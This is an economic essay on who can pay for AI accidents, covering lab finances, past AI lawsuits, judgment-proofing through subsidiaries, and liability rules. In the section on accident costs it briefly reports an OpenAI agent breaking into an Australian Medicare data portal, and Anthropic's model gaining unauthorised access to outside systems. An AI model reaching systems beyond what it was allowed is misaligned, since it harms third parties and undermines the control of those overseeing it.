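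How large a loss an AI deployer can absorb depends heavily on what kind of organization it is. A startup selling a product built on a rented model has very different finances from the frontier labs that train the most capable models, and both differ from large technology companies. Airlines, hospitals and public bodies mostly use AI in work they were already doing.

### Small firms that build on other companies' models

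Small businesses usually have little cash. The JPMorgan Chase Institute, in *Cash is King* (2016), examined the bank accounts of 597,000 small American businesses and found that the median one could cover 27 days of its usual spending if no more money came in. Venture-funded startups have more cash, but they plan to spend it.

By renting a model, such a firm can sell a product that could do far more damage than the firm could pay for. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update did not involve AI agents, but the accident closely resembled the one in the network example. Parametrix, a firm that models such losses for insurers, estimated that the crash cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4bn. That was more than CrowdStrike's revenue for the previous year. CrowdStrike survived, partly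 because its contracts limited what customers could claim. If a startup's agent did a hundredth of that damage, the losses would come to $54m, about the same as in the example.

Inability to pay probably influences risk-taking in this group more than anything else does. Continuation value, the future profit a firm would lose by failing, could offset it, but competitors can rent the same model, so many of these firms can't expect large profits. Fast-growing startups are the exceptions, but their more pressing danger is usually running out of cash before they become profitable. Business clients give firms in this group some reason to be careful, but mainly about failures that affect the clients themselves.

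### Trout's $20bn test

In December 2025 Trout asked whether the leading AI companies could pay an unexpected liability of $20bn. He chose that figure because he thought it was about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout works for an AI insurance business, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which he says did not fund the research. The companies he considered all train models, and most also deploy them in products such as ChatGPT.

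Using figures from around the middle of 2025, he found it very unlikely that a $20bn loss would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. But it could easily have bankrupted smaller companies such as Mistral, which was worth about $6bn, or Cohere, which had about $100m in annualised revenue. Most of these smaller companies' assets were algorithms, know-how and staff. Victims can't seize staff as compensation, and California, where many of the industry's engineers work, does not enforce contracts that stop them joining a competitor.

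Trout thought Anthropic might be an exception, because it could perhaps raise the money if the accident did not frighten its investors. He was unsure about OpenAI because it also depended on how its investors reacted, and it could quickly go bankrupt if they tried to sell their shares. He considered xAI safer than the other startups because it had a large supercomputer and the backing of Elon Musk, whose fortune Trout put at $374bn. Musk's money would help victims only if he chose to rescue xAI.

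Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the main distortion for the largest companies. This surprised him, because he and law professor Gabriel Weil had both argued that it was. He now gives more weight to the race for market share and to startups' fear of falling behind. As evidence that the race affects safety, he cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. He also thinks companies underinvest in safety research because competitors can use the results.

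Trout supports the conclusion with a thought experiment in which AI companies must hold $20bn in cash in case of an accident. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk would not behave much differently, even if the sum were $80bn. If he is right, the reason may only be that $80bn is a small amount to their companies. An executive unmoved by that requirement might still behave differently if the company had to pay for a $2tn catastrophe. The conclusion also doesn't weaken the case for his employer's product, because he argues that compulsory insurance could also reduce the harm done by the race.

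### The same test in late 2026

The finances of the leading labs have changed so much that several of Trout's answers are out of date.

| Company | Trout's figures, around mid-2025 | Could it pay $20bn then? | Late 2026 | Could it pay $20bn now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Net assets and revenue in the hundreds of billions | Almost certainly | Worth $3.8tn | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic | Annualised revenue of $2bn, worth $60bn | Probably not | Quarterly revenue of $17.0bn, worth $1.4tn | Yes |
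| OpenAI | Revenue of $3.7bn in 2024, worth $300bn | Unclear | Expected 2026 revenue of $35bn, seeking a valuation of $1.25tn | Probably, if investors keep funding it |
| xAI | Annualised revenue of $0.1bn, worth $80bn | More likely than other startups | Part of SpaceX, which is worth $1.95tn | Yes, if SpaceX pays |

Anthropic's position has improved the most. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's IPO prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7bn for the first half of 2026. But $72.4bn of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes it had issued. Its operating loss was only $693m, and its operations brought in $3.9bn more cash than they used.

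Anthropic had $131bn on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It raised another $81.3bn in November by selling shares (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0bn. In mid-2025, a $20bn judgment would have equaled about ten years of its revenue. It would now equal three and a half months of revenue, or less than a tenth of Anthropic's cash if the company has spent little of what it raised.

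OpenAI has a similar valuation but is much less able to absorb a large loss. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that the company expects to burn $45bn in cash this year and another $40bn in 2027. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and it has given investors more time to decide whether to join a $20bn funding round. A $20bn judgment would consume that whole round, or a little over five months of its current cash burn. OpenAI could in theory pay by selling 1.6% of itself, but investors who hesitate to fund its growth might be even more reluctant to fund payments to accident victims.

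Musk's AI company now belongs to SpaceX (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). SpaceX raised about $75bn in June and had a market value of about $1.95tn in November (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). SpaceX could therefore pay for a very large accident, but a parent company, like any other shareholder, is usually protected from its subsidiary's debts. The smaller companies on Trout's list could pay $20bn only if they were worth several times what they were in 2025.

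Slow growth looks like a much greater threat to Anthropic and OpenAI than a $20bn judgment. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800bn on computing power, by Mowshowitz's count. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that the company's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. OpenAI has commitments of $750bn through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Some suppliers might agree to renegotiate if revenue falls short.

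In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm in this situation becomes less careful because it wants to survive. This effect is probably the strongest influence on the frontier labs, which supports Trout's ranking even though the labs' finances have changed. Anthropic also has reasons to avoid accidents. Its owners have a business worth $1.4tn to lose, and Nolan reports that five customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, so an accident that frightened only a few of them would be expensive.

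### Harms larger than $20bn

A worse accident would again change which deployers can absorb the loss. The table gives each liability as a share of what the company was worth, or hoped to be worth, in late 2026.

| Company | $20bn | $200bn | $2tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6% | 16% | 160% |
| Anthropic | 1.4% | 14% | 143% |
| SpaceX | 1.0% | 10% | 103% |
| Microsoft | 0.5% | 5% | 53% |

A $200bn judgment would take nearly all of Anthropic's cash, and it would then need new money to meet its computing commitments. To pay the same judgment, OpenAI would have to raise ten times the amount it is struggling to raise now. Damages of $2tn would exceed the value of each company in the table except Microsoft, which could not quickly turn half of its value into cash.

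These percentages are also too optimistic, because a disaster would reduce the value of the company that caused it. A company can pay damages by selling new shares only if its business is still worth more than the damages after the disaster. OpenAI could cover $200bn this way if it kept more than 16% of a $1.25tn valuation, but to cover $500bn it would have to keep more than 40%. An accident that did $500bn of harm might well drive away customers or lead governments to restrict the product, and either could reduce the company's value by more than 60%.

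Trout's conclusion depends on the size of the harm. Suppose a lab worth $1.4tn could run tests that would lower the chance of a disaster by 0.5 percentage points. The tests would delay a launch, and the delay would raise the chance of losing the whole business to rivals by 0.6 points. The delay would therefore cost the owners $8.4bn on average (0.6% of $1.4tn).

If the disaster would do $20bn of harm, the tests would reduce expected damages by only $0.1bn. Because of competition, the lab would skip the tests rather than wait. It could already pay every victim in full, so giving it more money would not change its decision.

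Now suppose the disaster would do $2tn of harm. Testing would reduce expected harm by $10bn but save the owners at most $7bn (0.5% of the $1.4tn they could lose). They would still launch without testing. If they had to pay the full $2tn, testing would save them at least $10bn, which is more than the delay would cost, so they would wait. Here the lab skips the tests because of both the race and its inability to pay, and removing either would change its decision.

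How much the delay would harm society depends on whether rivals would serve the lab's customers equally well. The same was true of the startup that had no time to test.

### Large technology companies

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay for any AI accident so far, and for most that seem likely. Limited liability therefore has little effect on their ordinary decisions. They have more reason to worry about losing customers for their other products, as Google had in 2022.

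The fear of losing those customers to an AI rival pushes large companies to take more risk. Axios reported in June 2026 that Google planned to raise $80bn for its AI build-out, which suggests that this fear now outweighs the pressure to be cautious. Large companies can also deploy a product to a billion people, so a small chance of harm to each user can add up to a great deal of harm, which the company would pay for only if enough users sued.

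### Airlines, hospitals and public bodies

Established organisations that use AI often have more to lose than to gain. An airline might save some staff costs with a chatbot, but most of its profits do not depend on being the first to have one. If the chatbot goes badly wrong, the airline can switch it off and go back to helping customers by phone. The wish to protect an existing business and its reputation usually influences these organisations most. It can make them too cautious, particularly when managers would be blamed for a failure but get little credit for the savings.

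Hospitals vary more. Many have thin margins and could not pay a very large judgment without insurance. But if the only hospital in a district went bankrupt, its patients would lose far more than its owners or trustees, so governments are likely to rescue it. An organisation that expects a bailout has less reason to avoid the loss, a problem Trout discusses and economists call charity hazard. A hospital's doctors may still have strong personal reasons to be careful, because they could lose their licences.

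Public bodies can usually cover a large loss from taxes, although special legal protections may limit what victims can claim. No owner loses money when they pay, so officials have more reason to worry about their careers than about the agency's finances. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, in some cases after a self-learning system had marked their applications as risky (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). Compensation has cost billions of euros. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but the tax authority still operates.

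### What accidents and lawsuits have cost

None of the best-known AI accidents and disputes has bankrupted a deployer.

| Case | Victims | Known cost to the company | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Pedestrian | Undisclosed settlement | Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 |
| Cruise, 2023 | Pedestrian | Reported settlement of $8m–12m and about $2m in penalties | General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024 |
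| Air Canada, 2022 | Customer | C$812 | No visible effect on the airline |
| Character.AI, sued from 2024 | Teenage users and their families | Undisclosed settlements | The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Authors and publishers | $1.5bn | Anthropic continued to grow |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Australian government | Not known | The government planned stricter AI rules |

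In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving, and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks and stopped testing on public roads for about nine months. In 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a smaller company in which it also invested $400m.

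Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023 a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which ran her over and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff that December, and a year later General Motors stopped funding the taxi business after spending more than $10bn on it.

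The payments to the victim and the authorities came to roughly a thousandth of that spending. Losing the permits did far more damage, so a company in Cruise's position had a strong motive to avoid accidents in order to survive, but also a motive to hide them. Cruise omitted the dragging from a report to federal regulators and later admitted to prosecutors that the report was false.

Both parent companies could easily afford the cost of the accidents, but both eventually stopped developing robotaxis, though not only because of the accidents. The pandemic had badly hurt Uber's main business by the time it sold its self-driving unit, and General Motors blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition. Still, these cases do not suggest that a company keeps taking a risk just because it can pay for the consequences.

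Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline then refused him the discount. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay C$812. Few passengers would go to a tribunal for that amount, so a wealthy deployer that makes thousands of such mistakes may pay for only a few. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan identified the same problem with firms that nobody sues.

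Character.AI, a startup that lets people talk to invented characters, faced a more serious claim. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. Two months before Garcia sued, Google had reportedly paid about $2.7bn to license the startup's technology and hire its founders, and much of the money went to shareholders. The deal had commercial purposes, but it also took a lot of value out of a company that was about to be sued, much like the early dividend that van 't Veld and colleagues described. Garcia also sued Google and the founders. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with several families in January 2026.

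A single accident can lead to damages much larger than a small deployer could pay. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, notes in Tufts Now that a Florida jury awarded more than $240m against Tesla in 2025 over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software. That award was more than 48 times the assets of the $5m firm.

Anthropic's copyright case came closer to the limits of what a lab could pay. Authors sued the company for downloading pirated copies of their books, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5bn, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. US law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so the theoretical maximum was about $72bn, more than the $60bn Trout had valued the company at a few months earlier. Anthropic could afford the settlement because it had just raised $13bn from investors. The same settlement would have bankrupted Imbue, another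 lab on Trout's list, worth about $1bn.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus also disclosed cases in which its model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. The victims may have no contract with the lab and no way of knowing its agent might reach them. So far, the labs could have paid for the direct damage many times over, which suggests that inability to pay does not explain these failures.

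### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Most of the companies in these cases are rich or famous, which may reflect who gets sued and reported on rather than who causes most of the harm. Lawyers prefer defendants who can pay, which is one reason Garcia's lawsuit named Google as well as Character.AI. Journalists pay more attention to companies their readers have heard of.

Suppose 1,000 small deployers each have a 4% chance of an accident in a given year, and 100 large ones each have a 1% chance. On average, the small deployers cause 40 accidents a year and the large ones cause one. If every victim of a large deployer sues but only one in 40 victims of small deployers does, there will be one lawsuit against each group. Someone who divided the number of lawsuits by the number of deployers would conclude that small deployers were ten times safer, when each was four times as likely to have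 an accident.

The bias can also go the other way, because a large company may have enough lawyers to settle quietly, while a struggling startup may end up in a public bankruptcy. Neither kind of firm leaves a court record when it shelves a useful product for fear of an accident. The known cases are therefore very weak evidence of whether deployers are too cautious.

### AI use and safety practices by size

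Large organisations are more likely than small ones to use AI. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey in August 2025, 9.7% of businesses had recently used AI to produce goods or services, compared with about 12% of those with more than 250 employees. The gap is much wider in Eurostat's 2025 survey of EU businesses, where 17% of those with 10 to 49 employees used AI, compared with 30% of those with 50 to 249 and 55% of those with at least 250.

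Part of the difference between the two surveys comes from their questions. When the Census Bureau began asking whether businesses used AI in any function, its overall figure rose to about 17%.

Large firms' higher adoption rate does not show that they take more risks. A company with 10,000 employees is more likely than one with ten to have somebody using AI, even if each employee is equally willing to try it. Both surveys also count a bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot the same as a startup whose agent controls 3,000 networks. The adoption rate does not measure how carefully a firm tested its AI or whether the product was worth launching. Size is also an imperfect guide to ability to pay, because a large hospital may be deep in debt while a 20-person startup may have just raised $100m.

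McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025) found that people at organisations with at least $500m in annual revenue reported working to reduce more AI risks than people at smaller ones. They were much more likely to report managing privacy and cybersecurity risks, but no more likely to report dealing with inaccurate outputs. Large organisations may be responding to the threat of fines and lawsuits, which are well established for data breaches, or they may already have had privacy and security departments. The survey relied on self-reports and did not measure accidents.

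The richest companies that train models are not always the most careful. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI safety, asked a panel of experts to grade seven of them for its *AI Safety Index* in summer 2025. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while Meta and xAI each received a D. Trout thought Anthropic probably could not have paid a $20bn judgment. Meta could have paid one with little difficulty, so its D is hard to explain by an inability to pay. The grades reflect published policies and testing more than results, however, and seven companies are too few to separate the effect of wealth from the effect of founders' beliefs.

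## Passing risk to firms that cannot pay

A firm can limit what it would pay for an accident by running a risky system through a subsidiary with few assets. The firm with $50m could set up a subsidiary with $5m to run the network agent. Because limited liability protects parent companies too, victims of an accident could normally claim only the subsidiary's $5m. If the parent ran the agent itself, it would test the agent and face an expected cost of $1.4m. Through the subsidiary, it could skip the tests and reduce its expected cost to $0.2m. The parent would save $1.2m, but the victims' expected uncompensated loss would rise from nothing to $1.8m.

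Economists call this strategic judgment-proofing, which means deliberately arranging a business so that future accident victims cannot reach its money.

### Keeping assets away from victims

New York's taxi industry limited what accident victims could collect in several ways at once. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, recount that taxi and livery accidents in the city rose by 41% in the 1990s, and that many victims who won in court could not collect. Owners of large fleets divided their cabs among companies that held two or three each. A company's main asset was its medallions, the city licences that let a cab operate, worth about $275,000 apiece. Owners borrowed against the medallions, and a lender with a claim on one was paid before an injured pedestrian. Most cabs also carried very little insurance. In a well-known 1966 case, a New York court held that a cab company's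 lack of money was not by itself a reason to make its owner pay.

Owners can also take profits out before anyone has a claim on them, as in the early dividend that van 't Veld and colleagues described. Courts can reverse some payments that a company makes when it is already insolvent or trying to avoid paying its creditors, but either is much harder to prove when the payment came before the accident.

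A firm can also have someone else do the dangerous work. The French oil company Elf Aquitaine responded to tougher American rules on oil spills by giving up ownership of its oil before it was shipped to the United States. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) cites a 1990 press report of an entrepreneur who offered, for 10 cents a barrel, to own refiners' oil and bear the liability while it was at sea.

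All of these arrangements have ordinary uses too. Companies set up subsidiaries for tax reasons or to work with partners, and they offer collateral to get cheaper loans. The arrangement alone is therefore weak evidence of the motive.

### Why borrowing can make a firm more careful, then less

In Che and Spier's model, an owner must borrow to start a risky business. In their example, she needs $300 for a taxi medallion, which keeps its value and lets her earn another $200. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. The chance of an accident is 20%, or 10% if she makes an effort that she would pay up to $18 to avoid. She should make the effort, because it prevents $100 of expected harm.

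If the lender ranks ahead of victims, it can always take the medallion, so it runs no risk and charges no interest. The owner then has $200 to lose in an accident. Taking care saves her $20 on average (10% of $200), which is more than the $18 it costs her.

Suppose the law pays victims before the lender. After an accident, the victims take everything and the lender gets nothing, so the lender charges interest to cover that risk. Even if it expected her to be careful, it would want $333 back. That would leave her with only $167 to lose, and care would save her $16.70, less than the $18 it costs. The lender foresees that she won't be careful and charges still more.

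Senior debt, which is repaid before victims' claims, therefore makes the owner more careful if the amount she borrows stays the same. But it also gives her a reason to borrow more. She could borrow $500 against the medallion and all her future earnings, spend the extra $200 at once, and have nothing left to lose.

| How the owner borrows | Does she take care? | Her expected gain | Victims' expected unpaid loss | Combined result |
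|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300, lender ranks first | Yes | $162 | $80 | +$82 |
| $300, victims rank first | No | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| $500, lender ranks first | No | $200 | $200 | $0 |

Victims do worse when their claims rank first than when they rank behind a $300 loan, because there are twice as many accidents, even though victims collect more after each one. They do worst when the owner borrows $500, the amount she would choose.

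In the full model, the owner always borrows against the whole future value of the business and takes no care, even if the business could otherwise have paid for any accident. Each extra dollar she borrows is a dollar that victims cannot collect if the harm is large. Che and Spier would let lenders be paid before victims only up to the amount needed to start the business, which is $300 here. The owner would then gain nothing by borrowing more.

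Real firms rarely go this far. The owner in the model has no continuation value to protect, and her lenders know exactly what she will earn. Few banks would lend a startup the full value of profits that may never arrive, especially if its main assets are code and staff. The model better fits a company with steady subscription income.

### Small firms in dangerous industries

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) provide the best-known early evidence in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. They studied hazards that take years to cause disease, such as workers' exposure to dangerous substances. A small company handling such a substance can pay out its profits and close long before anyone falls ill. Ringleb and Wiggins thought that changes to American liability rules in the early 1970s gave large firms a reason to spin off this work. They compared the entry of small firms across US industries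 between 1967 and 1980 and concluded that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20%.

That is a very large effect to infer from counts of firms, which do not show who started them or why. A later paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, used differences between states' pollution laws and found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes where liability was strict, but that their number had not necessarily grown.

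The long delay also limits what the result implies for AI. A faulty update shuts down networks within hours, so the firm that sent it has no time to pay out its profits and close. Harms that appear slowly, such as years of biased decisions about job applicants, would be closer to the cases Ringleb and Wiggins had in mind.

### A ruling that protected parent companies

The US Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* gave researchers a much better test. American law makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, at an average cost of about $43m for sites on the government's priority list. Before the ruling, if a subsidiary could not pay, courts in some regions held its parent liable whenever the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. Courts elsewhere did this only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the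 broader standard, so parents in the regions that had used it suddenly had much more protection, while little changed for parents elsewhere.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in the two groups of regions between 1994 and 2003, using data on 6,953 parent companies. Plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. A badly run company or a change in one industry is unlikely to explain this increase, because the study compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals.

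The plants became about 15–17% less likely to improve their production processes in ways that reduce pollution, for instance by modifying equipment. They did not produce more or employ more people. In the terms used for the network agent, they reduced care without changing their activity level.

Akey and Appel also found that the increase came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers. The theory predicts this, because a parent's protection matters only if its subsidiary might run out of money. But the plants in these smaller groups also differed in other ways, so this result is less certain than the main one. Subsidiaries also became more likely to have a credit score in the riskiest range, perhaps because parents left less money in them.

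This is the strongest evidence that firms take less care when victims cannot reach their parent companies' money. The parents were as rich after the ruling as before it. But the evidence does not show that they created the subsidiaries to avoid liability, since the plants already belonged to subsidiaries when the Court ruled. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes more direct evidence on that question, from 7,400 sites owned by 67 American chemical groups, though a group may also put its factories in subsidiaries for other reasons.

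An increase of 5–9% is also fairly modest. Operating plants still had to follow separate rules on handling waste, which the ruling did not affect, so removing a parent's liability might have a larger effect on AI deployers that are less regulated.

### Why oil companies kept their own tankers

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded the next year by raising shipowners' liability and letting states set their own rules. Twenty of the 23 coastal states ended up with no limit on liability. Industry groups warned that big oil companies would stop carrying oil and leave it to small operators with old ships and few assets.

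The reverse seems to have happened. Brooks found that about 20 large oil companies carried 28.8% of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States in 1989 and 62.2% in 1990. By 1996 they carried about two-thirds. In Britain, where the law had not changed in this way, large companies' shipments rose by 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year.

Brooks explains this by the chance that a large company will have to pay for its contractor's accident. A court might find that it controlled the contractor or chose an incompetent one, and the public might blame it anyway. In the network agent example, a company that can pay for any harm faces an expected cost of $1.4m if it tests the agent and runs it itself. If it instead hired the $5m firm to run the agent and could not check whether that firm did the tests, the contractor would skip them and expect to lose $0.2m. If the large company were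 certain to owe the other $45m after an accident, it would expect to lose $1.8m. Contracting out would therefore be cheaper for the two firms together only if the chance of the large company having to pay were below two-thirds.

If the accident would do $100m of harm, that threshold falls to about 45%. Higher damages can make a company keep dangerous work in-house, because a contractor with little to lose is likely to cause expensive accidents. If the large company knew it would never pay damages, it would always prefer the contractor.

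The jump in Brooks's data is suspiciously sudden. The new law took effect only in August 1990, and the large companies' share of the American tanker fleet went from 31% in 1989 to 30% in 1990, then rose to 42% by 1996. These companies may have taken over running ships they did not own, or part of the jump may reflect how operators recorded voyages. The slower growth in the fleet share is easier to believe, and it still contradicts the industry's prediction.

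Some companies tried to distance themselves from spills. Many moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unfamiliar names, and Texaco took its name off its 31 tankers. Exxon renamed its shipping subsidiary but denied that it was trying to avoid liability.

### Old wells and small owners

When an oil or gas well runs dry, its owner must seal ("plug") it to stop it leaking methane or contaminating groundwater. This typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. If the last owner has gone out of business, the public pays or the well goes on leaking.

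*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed operators in a typical year, excluding large mergers. Wells with little revenue left were more likely to be sold, and they tended to go to companies with less revenue than the seller.

An innocent explanation for these sales is that small firms can run old wells more cheaply. A large company with expensive offices and engineers may lose money on a well that a local firm can operate at a profit, so selling the well keeps useful production going.

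The other explanation depends on who expects to pay for the plugging. Suppose a well will earn another $40,000 and then cost $100,000 to plug. The well is worth minus $60,000 to a company that will pay for the plugging. A small firm that plans to walk away would lose only the $10,000 it has deposited with the state as a guarantee, so the well is worth $30,000 to it. Both companies gain from a sale at any price between those two values, so the seller might pay the buyer to take the well.

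Both explanations predict that old wells will move to small firms, as Armitage acknowledges in Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*. Production after the sale helps to distinguish them. Sold wells produced about as much in total as similar unsold wells. Those sold to small firms produced less but were more likely to stay in production, which fits the innocent explanation.

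But among wells that had stopped producing, NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) found that those that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Wells that went from a large firm to a small one were about nine points less likely to have been plugged than wells that a large firm had kept. Lower operating costs do not easily explain this, because these wells were no longer producing.

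Armitage and colleagues adjusted for each well's age, depth and past output, and the gap persisted for up to ten years after the sale. They could not fully rule out the innocent explanation. A firm with low costs might keep an idle well unplugged in the hope that prices will rise, and sellers may know about problems that do not appear in the data. Both explanations can also apply to the same sale. In the example, a buyer with lower costs might earn $60,000 from the well instead of $40,000 but would still lose money if it had to pay for plugging.

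Carbon Tracker's *Event Horizon* examined two groups of wells sold to KP Kauffman, a private company in Colorado, and found that by the time of the sale the wells could no longer earn enough to pay for their clean-up. An analyst working with Carbon Tracker told High Country News that this was true even if the buyer had lower running costs. Carbon Tracker is a climate think tank and chose a striking case, so this example shows that such sales happen but not how common they are.

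### What AI providers' contracts cover

AI supply chains are similar, with thousands of small companies building products on a few rich companies' models. This again has an innocent explanation, since a startup that knows how dentists or accountants work may build them a better product than a large lab would.

The providers' contracts affect who pays when such a product causes harm. In the standard terms for business customers that they published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each capped most of their liability to a customer at what the customer had paid them in the previous 12 months, and excluded lost profits and other indirect losses. They did not promise accurate outputs, and they made customers responsible for checking them. Google Cloud set a similar cap. All three companies revise their terms often, and large customers can negotiate better ones.

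The main exception was intellectual property. All three agreed, subject to conditions, to defend paying customers against claims that the service or its outputs infringed someone's copyright. OpenAI's customers, in turn, had to cover the company's costs if a third party sued it over an application they had built. Anthropic's customers had to cover its costs for claims about the data they entered or about prohibited uses.

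Suppose the $5m firm pays a provider $0.3m a year for the model behind its network agent, and a fault in the model causes the $50m accident. Under these terms, the firm could probably recover no more than $0.3m from the provider. The businesses whose networks failed would have about $5.3m to share.

Those businesses never agreed to the cap, so they could sue the provider directly. But they would usually have to prove that the provider itself was careless, which is difficult when the deployer chose what the agent could do and skipped the tests. The EU's new product liability rules do not let a contract reduce what a victim can claim, but they compensate only individuals, not businesses.

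A publisher with a copyright claim against the same firm would be much better off, because the provider had promised to pay. The providers took on a risk that worried their customers and left deployers with most of the risks to strangers. We would expect such terms from bargaining between two parties who both have little reason to protect anyone else.

The terms do not fully protect a provider. If the owners of the networks sued the provider and won $45m, a promise by the deployer to cover the provider's costs would be worthless, because the deployer would be bankrupt. A provider that thought this likely would have a reason to check how small customers test their products, as some oil companies inspected the independent tankers they hired. Whether it does so probably depends on how likely courts are to hold it responsible.

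### Opportunity without proof of motive

There seems to be no good evidence that AI companies pass risk to poorer firms to avoid liability. Liability caps based on a year's fees were common in software contracts long before ChatGPT, and they apply to rich customers as well as poor ones. The frontier labs also court large corporations, which a provider would be unlikely to do if it wanted customers that could not pay. And the labs run chatbots and agents under their own names, so they have kept much of the risky deployment in-house, as the oil companies did with their tankers.

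Some deals have put assets out of victims' reach, but they had obvious commercial purposes. Google's deal with Character.AI took money out of the startup shortly before Megan Garcia's lawsuit, but it did not keep Google out of court. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that a separate company would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI. Trout had counted xAI's supercomputer in the company's favour, but victims cannot seize chips that a company only rents. Che and Spier treat renting assets like this as equivalent to senior debt. Even without any wish to avoid liability, xAI had a reason to use the arrangement, because it let the company raise billions of dollars from lenders who wanted the chips as security.

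AI deployers may have more opportunity than oil companies to pass risk to firms that cannot pay. An oil company needs a buyer willing to operate its well, while a software company could move an agent to a new subsidiary in an afternoon. Armitage and colleagues could track the wells because states record who operates each one. Most AI agents are not on any such register, so people outside the two companies might not notice a transfer until the agent harmed someone.

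## Liability rules for defendants with too little money

Raising the damages for an accident would not make the $5m firm more careful, because a $50m judgment would already take everything it has. A liability rule can change such a firm's behavior only if it makes escaping liability cheaper, collects from someone with more money, or charges the firm for smaller incidents before the disaster happens.

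### Strict liability or negligence

A negligence rule has a modest advantage when firms are short of money, since a firm needs $22.5m rather than $30m to have a reason to run the tests. It also gives overly cautious firms less reason to fear lawsuits. Its main weakness is that firms that can pay may still launch agents that do more harm than good.

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this weakness is serious enough that courts should apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that after a car accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. They would probably treat AI the same way, so a developer that had done all the usual safety work would owe nothing, even if it knew its safeguards were unlikely to hold. Nobody yet knows how to make very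 capable models reliably safe, so following accepted practice may not be enough to prevent harm.

His argument is strongest for developers that can pay damages. Strict liability would not change the behavior of the $5m firm, which skips the tests under either rule, and it would make some firms with a valuable future even more cautious. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld 2026) adds an objection based on the cost of insurance.

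### Asking less of poor firms

Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, found that courts can get a poor firm to take more care by lowering the legal standard. A firm meets the standard only if doing so costs less than the liability it avoids. In the earlier example with adjustable testing, the efficient amount of testing was $0.69m. If courts required that much, the $5m firm would spend nothing, because it expects to lose only $0.2m by not complying. If they required just under $0.2m, it would comply.

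| Firm's assets | Most testing the firm would do to escape liability | Chance of accident if courts require $0.69m | Chance of accident if courts require only what the firm would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $0.20m | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| $15m | $0.59m | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| $25m | $0.69m or more | 1.0% | 1.0% |

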